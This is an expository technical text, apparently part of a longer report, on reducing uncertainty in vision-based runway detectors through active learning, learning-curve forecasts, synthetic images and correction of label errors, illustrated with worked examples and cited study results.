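If the second term is larger than the first, epistemic uncertainty rises. Young's example has two independent random bits and a sensor that reports only whether they differ. In a landing system, J could be whether a technician has set the software to mirror the camera's picture, and Y whether the runway is to the left or right of the aircraft. Suppose all four combinations are equally likely. Before anyone sees a picture, knowing the setting would not help to guess the side, so the 1 bit of uncertainty about Y is entirely aleatoric.

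The camera then shows the runway on the left. The true side is as uncertain as before, because the picture may be mirrored, but anyone who knew the camera's setting could now work it out. The total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but the epistemic part has risen from 0 to 1 bit, because checking the setting would now remove uncertainty that nobody could act on before.

If a system updates its probabilities correctly, an observation cannot raise the total uncertainty on average. Any expected rise in the epistemic part must come with at least as large a fall in the aleatoric part. This qualifies Young's statement that further data from the training range can strictly hurt. In one of Young's simulations, two hypotheses agreed within the training range and differed outside it. Increasing the number of training points from 2 to 32 raised the epistemic uncertainty at a point just outside the range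 from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats. The extra points made each hypothesis's prediction more precise, so it mattered more which hypothesis was true. An engineer who tracked only the epistemic part would conclude that the extra data was harmful.

Some observations can raise even the total uncertainty. If 10 per cent of runways are exceptions, observing one new runway where the stripe marks the start lowers the total uncertainty about the next one from 1 bit to 0.68 bits. If the stripe does not mark the start on a second new runway, the total rises back to 1 bit.

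Uncertainty can also rise with more data because real networks do not update perfectly. Alamri and colleagues trained a network on a problem whose true probabilities they knew. With few examples, the network was overconfident and its predictions were far from the truth. As they added data, its uncertainty rose to the correct level and its predictions improved. They advise interpreting any change in uncertainty together with the change in how far the predictions are from reality.

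### Can a test tell which data are needed?

Young's analysis suggests a test for whether data from the training range contain information about the hidden quantity. If they contain none, the expected epistemic uncertainty cannot fall as more of them are collected, so a statistically significant fall shows that they contain some. Young ran the test ten times on each of two artificial problems, comparing 2 observations with 24. It detected a fall in all ten runs on the problem where more data helped, and in none on the other.

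Failing to see the uncertainty fall proves little, because it may be falling too slowly to notice. The test also needs trustworthy values of the epistemic uncertainty. Young could calculate these because the possible hypotheses were known in advance. For a runway detector, engineers would have to rely on a measure such as the disagreement within an ensemble, which can vanish while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same. They could then mistake the fall in disagreement for proof that the data had reduced the epistemic uncertainty.

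### Whether two terms are enough

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that popular definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. One school defines aleatoric uncertainty as the error that the best model in the chosen class would still make with unlimited data. Another defines it as the variation in the answer given the inputs, regardless of the model. In an invented example, a detector has a squared error of 10 square pixels, of which 4 come from noise, 3 from a wrong model and 3 from finite data. The aleatoric part is 7 square pixels under the first definition and 4 under the second.

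Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. Some researchers use the term for disagreement between the plausible models, while others, including Wimmer and colleagues, use it for how many models remain plausible. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep both words as rough labels, but they want authors to say what they mean by them and to focus on the sources of uncertainty and the task.

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace the confusion to a shortage of terms. Researchers want to discuss how uncertain a model is, how that would change with more data, how well the model performs and how much the data vary, and two words cannot cover all of these. The authors propose a definition of reducible uncertainty that requires three specifications:

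- a loss function, which determines how to measure uncertainty
- a learning method, meaning the procedure that engineers will really use to turn data into predictions
- a data-acquisition policy, which determines what further data they will collect.

The reducible part is the present uncertainty minus the uncertainty expected to remain after collecting unlimited further data under a given data-collection policy. The choice of policy stops mattering only if the model class contains the truth, the updating is exact, and the policy samples densely across all possible inputs. A training set with only old runways fails the last condition.

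Since nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues think it more useful to estimate how much a realistic number of new examples would reduce the uncertainty. They also warn against using mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, to estimate the long-run reduction. Some published results with small datasets suggest it would have been more accurate to assume that all the uncertainty would disappear.

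Sale, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) defend the traditional distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. According to Alamri and colleagues, they argue that critics have found faults in particular formulas but not in the distinction itself, and that the distinction is always relative to a stated setup, which specifies whether the data, the inputs or the model class may change. The same uncertainty can therefore be aleatoric in one setup and epistemic in another without contradiction. For example, for the detector with 10 square pixels of error, the table assumes a setup with unlimited data and a new camera with half the noise.

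| What engineers may change | Reducible | Irreducible |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 3 | 7 |
| Number of images and model class | 6 | 4 |
| Number of images, model class and camera | 8 | 2 |

An experiment by Alamri and colleagues shows that changing the model class can reduce uncertainty. Networks with one or two internal units were more uncertain than they should have been, even with 20,000 training examples. Using wider networks removed the excess uncertainty, but someone who could change only the amount of data would have mistaken it for noise.

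The two sides agree more than their titles suggest, since both make reducibility depend on what may change. The defence works when authors state the setup, but engineers get uncertainty estimates from an ensemble without a stated setup. The ensemble's epistemic estimate is the same whether or not anyone can photograph new runways.

Young anticipates the objection that nobody believes the literal definition, since most practitioners, if asked, would probably say that epistemic uncertainty is reducible in principle, by some data. Young replies that practitioners who say this concede the point, because "some data" is an unstated acquisition class. If the class includes every conceivable observation, the definition just restates the measure and doesn't help anyone decide what to collect.

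Young also argues that people still use the literal definition in practice, whatever they say they believe. Researchers validate an epistemic estimate by showing that it shrinks as the dataset grows, and at least one popular method has this decline built into its formula. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by gathering more data from the same distribution.

The reply is convincing about validation, because such a check would reject an estimate that correctly stayed at 1 bit for the new runway and accept one that wrongly fell to zero. It is weaker against systems that choose which images to label. If their pool of unlabelled images includes one of a new runway, labelling that image is the right step. Young's criticism applies when the pool contains only images like those already labelled.

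### What an engineer has to state

"This uncertainty is epistemic" is therefore not enough to justify a data-collection budget. A claim that an uncertainty is reducible needs five specifications:

- **Quantity:** what the system predicts, for which conditions, and how the engineer measures the uncertainty.
- **Inputs:** what information the system will have in use, including any sensor that the engineer proposes to add.
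- **Acquisition class:** which further observations the team can obtain, and from where.
- **Model and training:** whether the network may change, and how it will learn from the new data.
- **Budget:** how many observations the team can afford, and how large a reduction it expects from them.

For the stripe on new runways, one such claim might be that labelling two new runways would lower the expected epistemic uncertainty from 0.53 to 0.12 bits, with the same camera. That calculation assumes the network makes ideal use of the two labels. A network trained on thousands of pictures of old runways might not change much in response to two new labels, so the engineer would have to retrain it and measure the result on other new runways. The 0.47 bits of aleatoric uncertainty would remain unless the system received another input, such as an airport chart that shows where each runway starts.

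## Reducing uncertainty by choosing new training data

A camera on an aircraft can record thousands of pictures in an hour, but people have to mark the runway corners in every picture used to train a network. Active learning is meant to reduce this work by using the model's uncertainty to choose which examples people label and add to the training data.

*JUCAL* suggests summing the epistemic and aleatoric estimates separately over a set of new images before paying for labels, to see whether more labels or additional measurements are likely to help more. This check takes little effort, but it is only as reliable as the division between the two estimates.

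### The active learning loop

Engineers start with a small labelled training set, a large pool of unlabelled images and a separate labelled test set. They then repeat five steps:

1. Estimate: the current network or ensemble processes every image in the pool, and software computes an uncertainty for each.
2. Rank: a selection rule, known as an acquisition function, turns the estimates into scores and sorts the images.
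3. Label: people label the images with the highest scores, which then move from the pool to the training set.
4. Retrain: the engineers train the network again on the larger set, often from scratch.
5. Test: they measure the error on the test set and decide whether to continue.

Retraining after every label would take too long, so engineers usually label a batch at a time. But the 30 highest-ranked pictures may all show the same runway from slightly different positions, and labeling the first might have removed most of the uncertainty about the other 29.

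### Two rules for choosing an image

One long-established rule chooses the image whose label should give the most information about the network's parameters. MacKay proposed it in 1992, Houlsby and colleagues popularised it in 2011 as Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), and Gal and colleagues applied it to deep image networks in 2017. BALD scores each image by the mutual information from the entropy division, which is the total entropy minus the average of the networks' entropies. This score is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

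BALD ignores where the network will be used. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, propose a rule that counts only information about the predictions that matter, the expected predictive information gain (EPIG). Engineers supply target images that represent the intended use, which need no labels. If y is the unknown label of the candidate x, and y* the unknown label of a target image, then

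EPIG(x) = average of I(y; y*) over the target images

For example, suppose four equally plausible networks judge whether an image patch shows a runway. The aircraft will land only on dark asphalt, and each network gives every target image the same probability that it gives the asphalt patch in the pool of candidate training data.

| Patch in the pool | Network A | Network B | Network C | Network D | BALD (bits) | EPIG (bits) |
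|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale desert concrete | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Dark asphalt | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

BALD selects the desert patch because its label would rule out two of the four networks. The remaining two would still make opposite predictions about asphalt, so the label would not improve any landings. If people instead label the asphalt patch "runway", networks A and B become nine times as plausible as C and D. The probability that a similar patch shows a runway rises from 50 to 82 per cent, which lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.68.

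EPIG can also give low scores to images of a rare danger. If 1 per cent of landings are on desert runways, the desert patch scores only 0.01 bits and the asphalt patch scores about 0.32. The desert patch scores higher only if desert runways make up more than about 24 per cent of the target images. Engineers who worry about those landings can raise their share above that level, so choosing the target images is partly a safety decision.

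*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) examined EPIG earlier, along with a rule that subtracts from BALD whatever would remain unknown even after labelling a given test set. Young's formula for the value of an observation includes a similar subtraction.

Bickford Smith and colleagues compared the rules on a simulated problem with two inputs and a budget of 50 labels, repeating each run 100 times. With a pool of 100,000 examples, BALD did far worse than random selection. A larger pool contains more unusual examples, which BALD tends to pick even when the pool comes from the same distribution as the data the network will be used on. EPIG did not have this problem.

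The team also used images of handwritten digits. In one version, the task was to tell 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG beat both BALD and random selection, and its lead over BALD was larger than in the versions where every digit mattered. EPIG still performed well when the team drew the target images from the pool. However, it needs more computation because it compares every candidate with many target images.

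### Does uncertainty choose better than chance?

Random selection needs no uncertainty estimate and produces a training set that resembles the pool. Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, conjectured that epistemic uncertainty would guide selection better than aleatoric uncertainty, because only epistemic uncertainty reflects something the model could learn.

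The team's later experiments largely supported this. For a classifier that judges each case by its neighbours in the training data, selecting new data by epistemic uncertainty worked best and selecting by aleatoric uncertainty worked worst, with total uncertainty and random selection in between. Decision trees gave similar results. For logistic regression, a linear model, all three uncertainty measures worked about equally well and beat random selection. Gruber and colleagues cite this work as evidence that separating the two kinds of uncertainty is useful, but none of the models tested was a deep network.

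Hofman and colleagues found much less support with neural networks. On two tabular datasets, their networks started with 1,000 labelled examples and received 1,000 more in each of ten rounds. Most uncertainty methods failed to beat an ordinary network that learned from random examples. None beat an ordinary network with margin sampling, which selects the examples whose two highest class probabilities are closest. Total uncertainty consistently did better than epistemic uncertainty alone. They suspect this is because aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundary between two classes, where labels help a network place the boundary.

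On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, ensembles clearly beat a single network that used margin sampling. Most of that advantage came from the ensembles' better predictions, since ensembles trained on randomly chosen images already matched the single network.

Paplhám and colleagues ran a similar test on CIFAR-10, starting with 1,000 labels and adding 1,000 in each of nine rounds. An ordinary network averaged 77.6 per cent accuracy over the rounds when the images were chosen at random. Selecting images by dropout's epistemic estimate raised the average to 78.6 per cent, and selecting by its total estimate raised it to 78.7 per cent. Another method selected the images furthest from the training data in feature space and averaged only 67.3 per cent, although its network was as accurate as the ordinary one when both were trained on the full training set. Selecting by that method's aleatoric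 estimate gave 73.3 per cent. As with BALD, choosing the most unusual images seems to have wasted labels.

The choice of epistemic measure also matters. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) reports that a measure derived from the zero-one loss, which counts only whether the chosen class is right, consistently beat other measures in active learning. For an ensemble, this measure is

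average of the networks' highest probabilities − highest average probability

This measure is zero when all the networks favour the same class, however much their confidence differs. The images chosen for labelling are therefore those where the networks favour different classes. In CIFAR-10 tests by Paplhám and colleagues, the measure did better than mutual information for seven of the nine methods where the results differed, but usually by less than one percentage point.

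Random selection is hardest to beat when the pool already resembles the intended use and its classes are balanced. It can also outperform uncertainty-based selection when the pool contains many irrelevant outliers or the uncertainty estimates are poor. On easy tasks, the selection rule makes little difference because every rule soon reaches nearly the same accuracy.

### Selecting by the true error

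A perfect uncertainty estimate would not necessarily solve these problems. Paplhám and colleagues used their datasets with several human labels per image to calculate the network's true regret on each image in the pool, then selected the images with the highest regret. Engineers could not do this in practice because it requires the labels in advance.

On seven datasets, the networks usually started with 500 images and received 500 more in each of eight rounds. The table shows the accuracy in per cent, over three repetitions, for networks trained on each image's majority label.

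| Dataset | Random, average over rounds | True regret, average over rounds | Random, last round | True regret, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benthic | 65.3 | 60.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 |
| MiceBone | 77.1 | 77.5 | 78.0 | 80.4 |
| Pig | 51.0 | 47.7 | 51.9 | 52.3 |
| Plankton | 87.2 | 85.6 | 87.5 | 89.9 |
| Treeversity#1 | 77.2 | 74.1 | 78.9 | 78.5 |
| Treeversity#6 | 76.2 | 73.2 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Turkey | 81.7 | 80.9 | 82.9 | 85.5 |

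Averaged over the rounds, selecting by true regret was worse than random selection on six of the seven datasets, but after the last round it was better on five. It probably selects difficult images that a network with few examples cannot yet learn from, so the benefit appears in later rounds. The average therefore matters more to an engineer with a small budget, and the final accuracy to one who can complete every round.

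Selecting training data by ordinary scores from the same network, such as entropy, gave a higher average accuracy than selecting by true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons. On MiceBone, a set of microscope images and the closest of these datasets to medical perception, selecting by entropy gave an average accuracy of 79.1 per cent.

Part of the explanation is that regret describes the current error on one image, whereas a label is valuable if it reduces the error on many. A network might be badly wrong about a runway painted in unique colours, and labelling it would correct that one runway. The ideal rule, called expected error reduction, is

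value of a label = average regret over all images now − expected average regret after retraining with the label

Calculating this exactly for a pool of 10,000 images and two possible labels would take 20,000 training runs to choose a single image.

Ambiguous images are probably also part of the reason that selecting training data by true regret did worse than selecting it at random. When people disagree about an image, the majority label hides the disagreement, and a network trained on such labels becomes overconfident and has high regret. Adding more majority labels does not fix this. When the networks instead learned from the full distribution of people's labels, selecting by true regret was typically only 0.2 per cent worse than random selection, down from 3.9 per cent.

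In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion about the same quantity. They trained a generative model on photographs and used it to produce new images, for which they could calculate the exact probability of every class. On images from up to 1,000 classes, choosing which images to label by their true regret raised accuracy 1.6 times as much as choosing by entropy with the same number of labels. It also needed 47.8 per cent fewer labels to reach the same intermediate accuracy. A perfect classifier would have been wrong on only 4 per cent of these images, so a high regret nearly always meant that there was something to learn. This low error rate may explain why the two studies disagree. Real photographs could resemble the images in either study.

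### How fast more data reduces the error

Whichever images engineers add, they need to know how many it will take. A common forecast is the learning curve

error = floor + A × n^(−α)

where n is the number of training examples, A sets the size of the reducible part and α determines how quickly it shrinks. The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. To halve the reducible part, n must grow by a factor of 2^(1/α).

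| α | Data needed to halve the reducible part |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as much |
| 0.5 | 4 times as much |
| 0.25 | 16 times as much |
| 0.135 | about 170 times as much |

The invented detector from earlier has an error of 10 square pixels, of which 3 depend on the amount of data and 7 do not. If it learned from 22 runways and α is 0.25, engineers need 352 runways to reduce the error to 8.5 square pixels. To reduce it to 7.75, they need 5,632 runways, more than five times as many as *LARD 2.0* contains.

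Forecasting from a few measurements is risky because a slow decline to a low floor can look like a fast decline to a high one. Suppose the detector's error is 10 with 22 runways and 9.12 with 88. Both measurements fit a curve with a floor of 7 and α = 0.25, but they also fit one with a floor of about 8.8 and α = 1. Under the second curve, most of the possible improvement has already happened by 88 runways.

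Khorasani and colleagues could avoid this ambiguity because they knew the floor. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on generated pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals. Its average regret was 0.160 nats with 100 pictures and 0.090 with 1,000, which corresponds to α = 0.25. Extending that curve to 10,000 pictures gives 0.051, but the measured value was 0.033. Progress then slowed, with regret falling only to 0.026 at 40,000 pictures. A vision transformer without prior training barely improved, going from 0.131 with 100 pictures to 0.117 with 40,000. A learning curve therefore applies only to one network and one training method, and even then α can change as the training set grows.

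Rare, dangerous cases are much harder to forecast. Suppose a taxiway that resembles the runway appears in one approach image in 1,000, and the detector fails on half of those images. If its overall failure rate is 1 per cent, eliminating these failures would lower the rate to 0.95 per cent. A test set of 10,000 images would contain about ten such taxiways, and chance alone would shift the measured failure rate by about 0.1 percentage points, so the learning curve would show nothing unusual before the problem was fixed or afterwards.

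The detector's error on these taxiways depends mainly on how many of them are in the training set. Engineers who collect images at random need about 100,000 to obtain 100 examples, and 1.6 million to obtain 1,600. Searching a map for airports with such taxiways would be far quicker, but only if the engineers already suspect that the detector has trouble with them.

### How the loop can go wrong

The loop can use up its budget on images that are too ambiguous to learn from. If water on the lens hides the far end of the runway, the label is partly a guess, so the network remains uncertain about similar images and the rule selects more of them. Paplhám and colleagues also selected images by their true aleatoric uncertainty, meaning how much people disagreed about the label. With majority labels, average accuracy was lower than with random selection on all seven datasets. On Benthic, it was 58.1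 per cent, compared with 65.3 per cent for random selection.

This is consistent with the finding that an aleatoric estimate can be useful, because a network's estimate of noise is also affected by a lack of training data. It can therefore identify images near a class boundary that are clear to a person.

Selection also distorts later measurements of the error. Suppose a pool contains 900 ordinary images, on which the detector fails 2 per cent of the time, and 100 difficult ones, on which it fails 30 per cent of the time. The true failure rate is 4.8 per cent. The rule selects 100 images, of which 80 are difficult. Before retraining, the measured failure rate will be about 24.4 per cent on the selected images and about 2.6 per cent on the remaining 900.

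If every image had a known, nonzero chance of selection, the engineer could correct the estimated error rate by giving more weight to images that were unlikely to be chosen. A rule that always selects the images with the highest uncertainty scores gives the others no chance, so no weighting can recover the true error rate. The test set must therefore be a separate sample that represents the intended use, and it must not be used to train the network or choose training data.

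The loop also misses confident mistakes that all the networks share. If every network in an ensemble assigns a 99 per cent probability to a certain highway being a runway, the image will rank near the bottom every time, so nobody will label it. Some engineers stop the loop once the epistemic uncertainty is low for every image left in the pool, but a pool full of these shared mistakes would also meet that criterion.

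A more cautious estimate helps to some extent. Forsberg and colleagues describe a benchmark by Henne and colleagues that counted confident mistakes. All the uncertainty methods did better than ordinary softmax probabilities, but no method was best overall. The methods that needed only a single run flagged more mistakes, but they also flagged more correct answers, which would use up labels in active learning.

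Spending part of the labelling budget on randomly chosen images is a simple safeguard against confident mistakes. If the network is confidently wrong on one image in 500, a random sample of 1,000 will include two such images on average, and the chance of finding at least one is about 86 per cent. For a mistake that occurs once in 100,000 images, the chance is only 1 per cent.

Retraining can also cause errors on images that the old detector handled correctly. Suppose the old detector fails on 50 of 1,000 test images and the new one on 40. The new one may have corrected 25 failures and introduced 15 others, some of them on runways where the old detector was reliable. The overall failure rate doesn't show this, so engineers have to compare the two detectors image by image and runway by runway. Part of the change will come from chance in training, which they can estimate by retraining on the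 old data. Any earlier safety evidence applies only to the old detector.

More training data does not guarantee better performance, even on average. When Paplhám and colleagues added random CIFAR-10 images, average regret rose from 0.54 nats at 9,000 labels to 0.59 nats at 10,000, though this could be chance because they ran only three repetitions. They saw a larger failure when they trained networks to estimate people's ages from photographs, with one label per photograph. One network had a typical error of 7.3 years when they selected photographs at random, 17.4 years when they used the network's own epistemic estimate, and 26.9 years when they used its true regret. Selecting by true regret usually worked better than random selection on this task, but here the training had diverged, and a team that installed each new version automatically would have put the faulty network into service.

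### Filling known gaps with synthetic images

Active learning can select only images already in the pool. If the pool contains no desert runways, engineers have to photograph some or generate images of them. Forsberg and colleagues point out that flight tests are expensive and that some conditions are too dangerous to fly in. A simulator can produce such conditions, and software can vary the sun's position, the surface type and the approach angle within set limits. The simulator also provides the labels at almost no cost. Forsberg and colleagues recommend writing down the properties the dataset must have before creating it, as engineers do with other requirements.

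The drawback of training on synthetic images is transfer error, the additional error a network makes on real images because it learned from synthetic ones. Forsberg and colleagues cite Gaidon and colleagues, who compared three ways to train a network for use on real images. Training only on synthetic images gave the lowest accuracy, training only on real images did better, and training on synthetic images first and then on real ones did best.

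Adding more synthetic images does not remove transfer error. Suppose the invented detector could learn from unlimited synthetic runways. This would eliminate the 3 square pixels of error due to limited data but add 1.5 of transfer error. Its error would then be 8.5 square pixels, the same as with 352 real runways. With more than 352 real runways, the real images would be the better training set.

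A small difference between artificial and real images may be harmless even when a slightly larger one is not. Khorasani and colleagues added noise to their training images and tested the networks on images without noise. Pixel values ranged from −1 to 1.

| Standard deviation of the added noise | Accuracy on held-out pictures from the training source (%) | Accuracy on clean pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
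| 0 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| 0.05 | 98.1 | 97.6 |
| 0.10 | 98.0 | 95.7 |
| 0.15 | 98.0 | 76.9 |

The last figure is an average of three runs that differed widely. In every row, the network did well on held-out pictures from its own training source, so a test on those pictures would not have revealed the failure. A detector whose desert training images came from a simulator could fail in the same way, and only a test on photographs of real desert runways, kept out of training, would reveal it.

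## Reducing noise with better labels, sensors and inputs

More training images of the same kind do not reduce the noise in a detector's task. But that noise is irreducible only for a given set of labels and inputs, and engineers can often change both. They can correct the labels, add another measurement to the network's inputs, or combine several measurements of the same thing.

### Mistakes and real disagreement

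Wrong labels act as noise in a network's training data. Suppose patches with a certain appearance always show a runway, but annotators mark 5 per cent of them "highway" by mistake. Networks that learn these labels perfectly all give "runway" a probability of 95 per cent. The entropy of that prediction is 0.29 bits, and the standard division counts all of it as aleatoric. Reducing the wrong labels to 1 per cent lowers the entropy to 0.08 bits, with the same camera and the same number of images.

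Having several people label each example is one way to reduce label noise. If three annotators each independently make mistakes 5 per cent of the time, their majority vote is wrong only 0.7 per cent of the time. Voting does not help if all three make the same mistake because the image is blurred.

Annotators can disagree without any of them being wrong. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) defines an annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, and human label variation as different labels given for valid reasons. To separate the two, annotators explained each label and then judged whether each explanation supported its label. Someone who clicks on the wrong class can't justify that label afterwards, but two people who place the far end of a hazy runway a few pixels apart may both have good reasons.

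Real disagreement can account for a large share of conflicting labels. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between language models' answers. More than 30 per cent of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were purely mistakes. A runway corner has a true position, so mistakes probably account for more of the conflicts between runway-corner labels.

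Engineers should correct labelling mistakes but keep a record of disagreement between annotators, which is lost in a majority label. A soft label preserves it by giving a probability for each class. If 8 of 11 annotators see a runway, the soft label gives "runway" a probability of 73 per cent. According to Gruber and colleagues, accounting for who gave each label can also reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example, if one annotator always marks the outer edge of a painted line and another always marks the inner edge, their labels differ by the width of the line. Knowing which annotator made each label removes that variation.

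Discarding the disputed images would be simpler but possibly dangerous. *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2025) found that annotators' agreement on a lesion's outline was associated with malignancy. Irregular borders are hard to trace and often a sign of cancer, so a team that dropped the disputed images would tend to lose malignant cases, which matter most. A network could also predict the level of agreement from the image alone, with an average error of about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the image, and a clearer image might reduce it.

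### Finding and rechecking suspect labels

Checking every label again is expensive, so engineers use a trained network to rank the labels by how doubtful they are. Active learning looks for unlabelled images on which the network is uncertain, whereas the most suspicious labels are those that the network confidently contradicts. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used datasets in four steps:

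1. They computed class probabilities for each example with a network that had not trained on that example.
2. From these probabilities they estimated how often annotators confuse each pair of classes, and so how many labels are wrong in total.
3. For each example, they subtracted the highest probability of any other class from the probability of the given label, and flagged that number of examples with the lowest results.
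4. They showed flagged examples to five people each, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

If an image is labelled "highway" and the network assigns a probability of 97 per cent to "runway" and 2 per cent to "highway", the result is −0.95, which puts the image near the top of the list.

On average, reviewers confirmed that 51 per cent of the flagged labels were wrong. The rate was 54 per cent for ImageNet but only 20 per cent for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. One image flagged by mistake showed a runway from inside a cockpit, with part of the aircraft's nose visible. An automatic correction would have replaced its correct label with a wrong one. Of the 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet, 1,428 could be fixed with an alternative label that most reviewers accepted. For the rest, either most reviewers saw both the original and the alternative object,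 most saw neither, or there was no majority.

*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2022) ranks labels by how likely they are to be correct and by how difficult the image is to label, since a difficult image may need several more opinions. In experiments on ordinary and medical images, cleaning the labels reduced the harm that wrong labels did to training and evaluation.

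A single mistake can also spread through a dataset. *Robust multi-label surgical tool classification in noisy endoscopic videos* started with labels for whole videos of operations. Copying them to every frame multiplied the errors, so the team used an ensemble to select the 24,997 frames with the highest error for correction by hand. In *LARD 2.0*, a wrong coordinate for one runway would spoil all 30 of its pictures, but correcting it would fix them all. If the networks have learned the mistake, however, their predictions will match the wrong label, and ranking images by error will not find it.

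### How many labels are wrong

In the ten datasets that Northcutt and colleagues studied, an average of at least 3.3 per cent of examples had wrong labels, ranging from 0.15 per cent for handwritten digits to about 10 per cent for quick sketches. Those tasks mostly involve identifying what an example shows. A detector also has to locate objects, and the usual labelling mistake in detection data is an object that nobody labelled.

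In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) looked for labeling mistakes in KITTI, a dataset of street scenes for automated driving. They had people relabel the pedestrians in 1,497 images that originally had 896 pedestrian labels. Under fairly strict rules, which left out very small figures and regions the original annotators had deliberately skipped, 206 pedestrians had missing or badly placed labels. Without those restrictions, the number was 862.

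Their experiment also shows that correcting labels can make them worse. In the quickest procedure, 11 people judged whether a box contained a pedestrian, which took about 38 seconds of work per box and introduced more errors than it removed. Asking two simpler questions, whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, and collecting extra answers for disputed boxes gave better results but took about 78 seconds per box. The average width of the 95 per cent confidence interval for a soft label fell from 0.41 to 0.26, so chance was less likely to move a box across the threshold for counting as a pedestrian.

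Using a detector to propose boxes saved much of the work of drawing them, but the detectors missed many errors. In one comparison, one detector found 186 of 330 missing or misplaced pedestrians and another found 260. With looser rules on size, detectors missed up to 66 per cent of the errors.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026) extended the work to four datasets and all their classes. Annotators marked every possible object in three rounds, others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people judged each object's class. Experts then searched a sample of the images for objects still missing.

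| Dataset | Objects missing from the original labels (%) | Objects missing from the new labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 11.1 | 3.8 |
| COCO | 13.1 | 6.1 |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6 | 9.3 |
| KITTI | 41.5 | 11.6 |

The KITTI figure includes regions that the original annotators skipped on purpose, so part of it comes from a stricter labeling rule, not carelessness. A separate recheck in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) also found many missing boxes. Its reviewers started with 566 boxes in 97 KITTI images, removed 41 and added 430. All but five of the additions were cars, mostly distant, partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the image.

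Wrong class labels were much rarer than missing objects, at 1.4 to 3.9 per cent, and relabelling did not lower that rate. People also tend to accept a proposed class. For kitchen objects in COCO, showing a proposed class raised its average probability by 16.8 percentage points, and a statistical correction reduced this bias to 7.2 points. The bias did not appear on KITTI.

The 2026 study also compared automatic ways to find the errors. The simplest ranks a detector's unmatched boxes by confidence, and it beat three specialised methods on every dataset. On KITTI, 57 per cent of its proposals were real errors and it found 62 per cent of all errors. On Pascal VOC the figures were 37 and 54 per cent. Earlier tests had mostly used artificial errors, which seem to be easier to find.

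### When the test labels are wrong

Errors in the test labels limit how accurately a test can measure a detector's failure rate. If 3.3 per cent of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector will appear to fail on 3.3 per cent of the images, so the test cannot confirm a failure rate of one in a thousand. A detector that has learned the annotators' mistakes will score higher on this test than the perfect one.

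Northcutt and colleagues found that large networks reproduced systematic labelling mistakes in ImageNet more than small ones did. On the mislabelled images, large networks scored higher than small ones against the original labels but lower against the corrected labels. Correcting the test set did not change the overall ranking, but the small ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6 per cent.

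The effect was much larger for KITTI. The table shows the average precision Penquitt and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Detector | Original test labels | Corrected test labels |
|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 |

The first two detectors were trained on KITTI's own labels and learned from them to ignore small and distant objects. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, was not tuned on those labels. The paper describes the rankings as largely stable across the four datasets, but in this case the order reversed. An engineer who trained and tested on the original KITTI would have chosen the wrong detector if distant objects mattered.

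Some label errors come from the recording equipment. A rotating laser scanner takes 100 milliseconds per turn, during which a car at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) found boxes that fitted the points where the laser had hit the car but were labelled with a different time. The boxes were up to 2.5 metres out of place, and the error grew with speed. More annotators would not have helped, because each would have fitted the box to the same points. The correction estimated each vehicle's motion and moved the points to where they would have been at the labelled time.

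To see whether such label errors affect test results, the team added errors of the measured size to the test labels of Argoverse 2, another driving dataset. A detector's average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a drop larger than its original 2.3-point lead over an earlier detector. The measured errors came from the ten sequences with the fastest traffic, so typical errors are probably smaller. Timing would matter even more for a landing aircraft. At 70 metres per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds between the picture and the recorded position shifts the label by 7 metres.

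Where experts disagree, testing against a single label also favours models that happen to match the label over those whose stated uncertainty is realistic, according to *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025). *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) notes, for example, that a system with 94 per cent accuracy against contested diagnoses is not necessarily right about the patient 94 per cent of the time.

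### Adding a measured variable

Better labels do not change the input, so if the picture does not contain the answer, the network needs another measurement. For the camera whose mount bends in the heat, the variance of a corner's position when the temperature is unknown equals the average variance when it is known, plus the average squared shift in the corner's mean position due to temperature. This squared shift cannot be negative, so under the true distribution, adding an input variable can never raise the average remaining variance.

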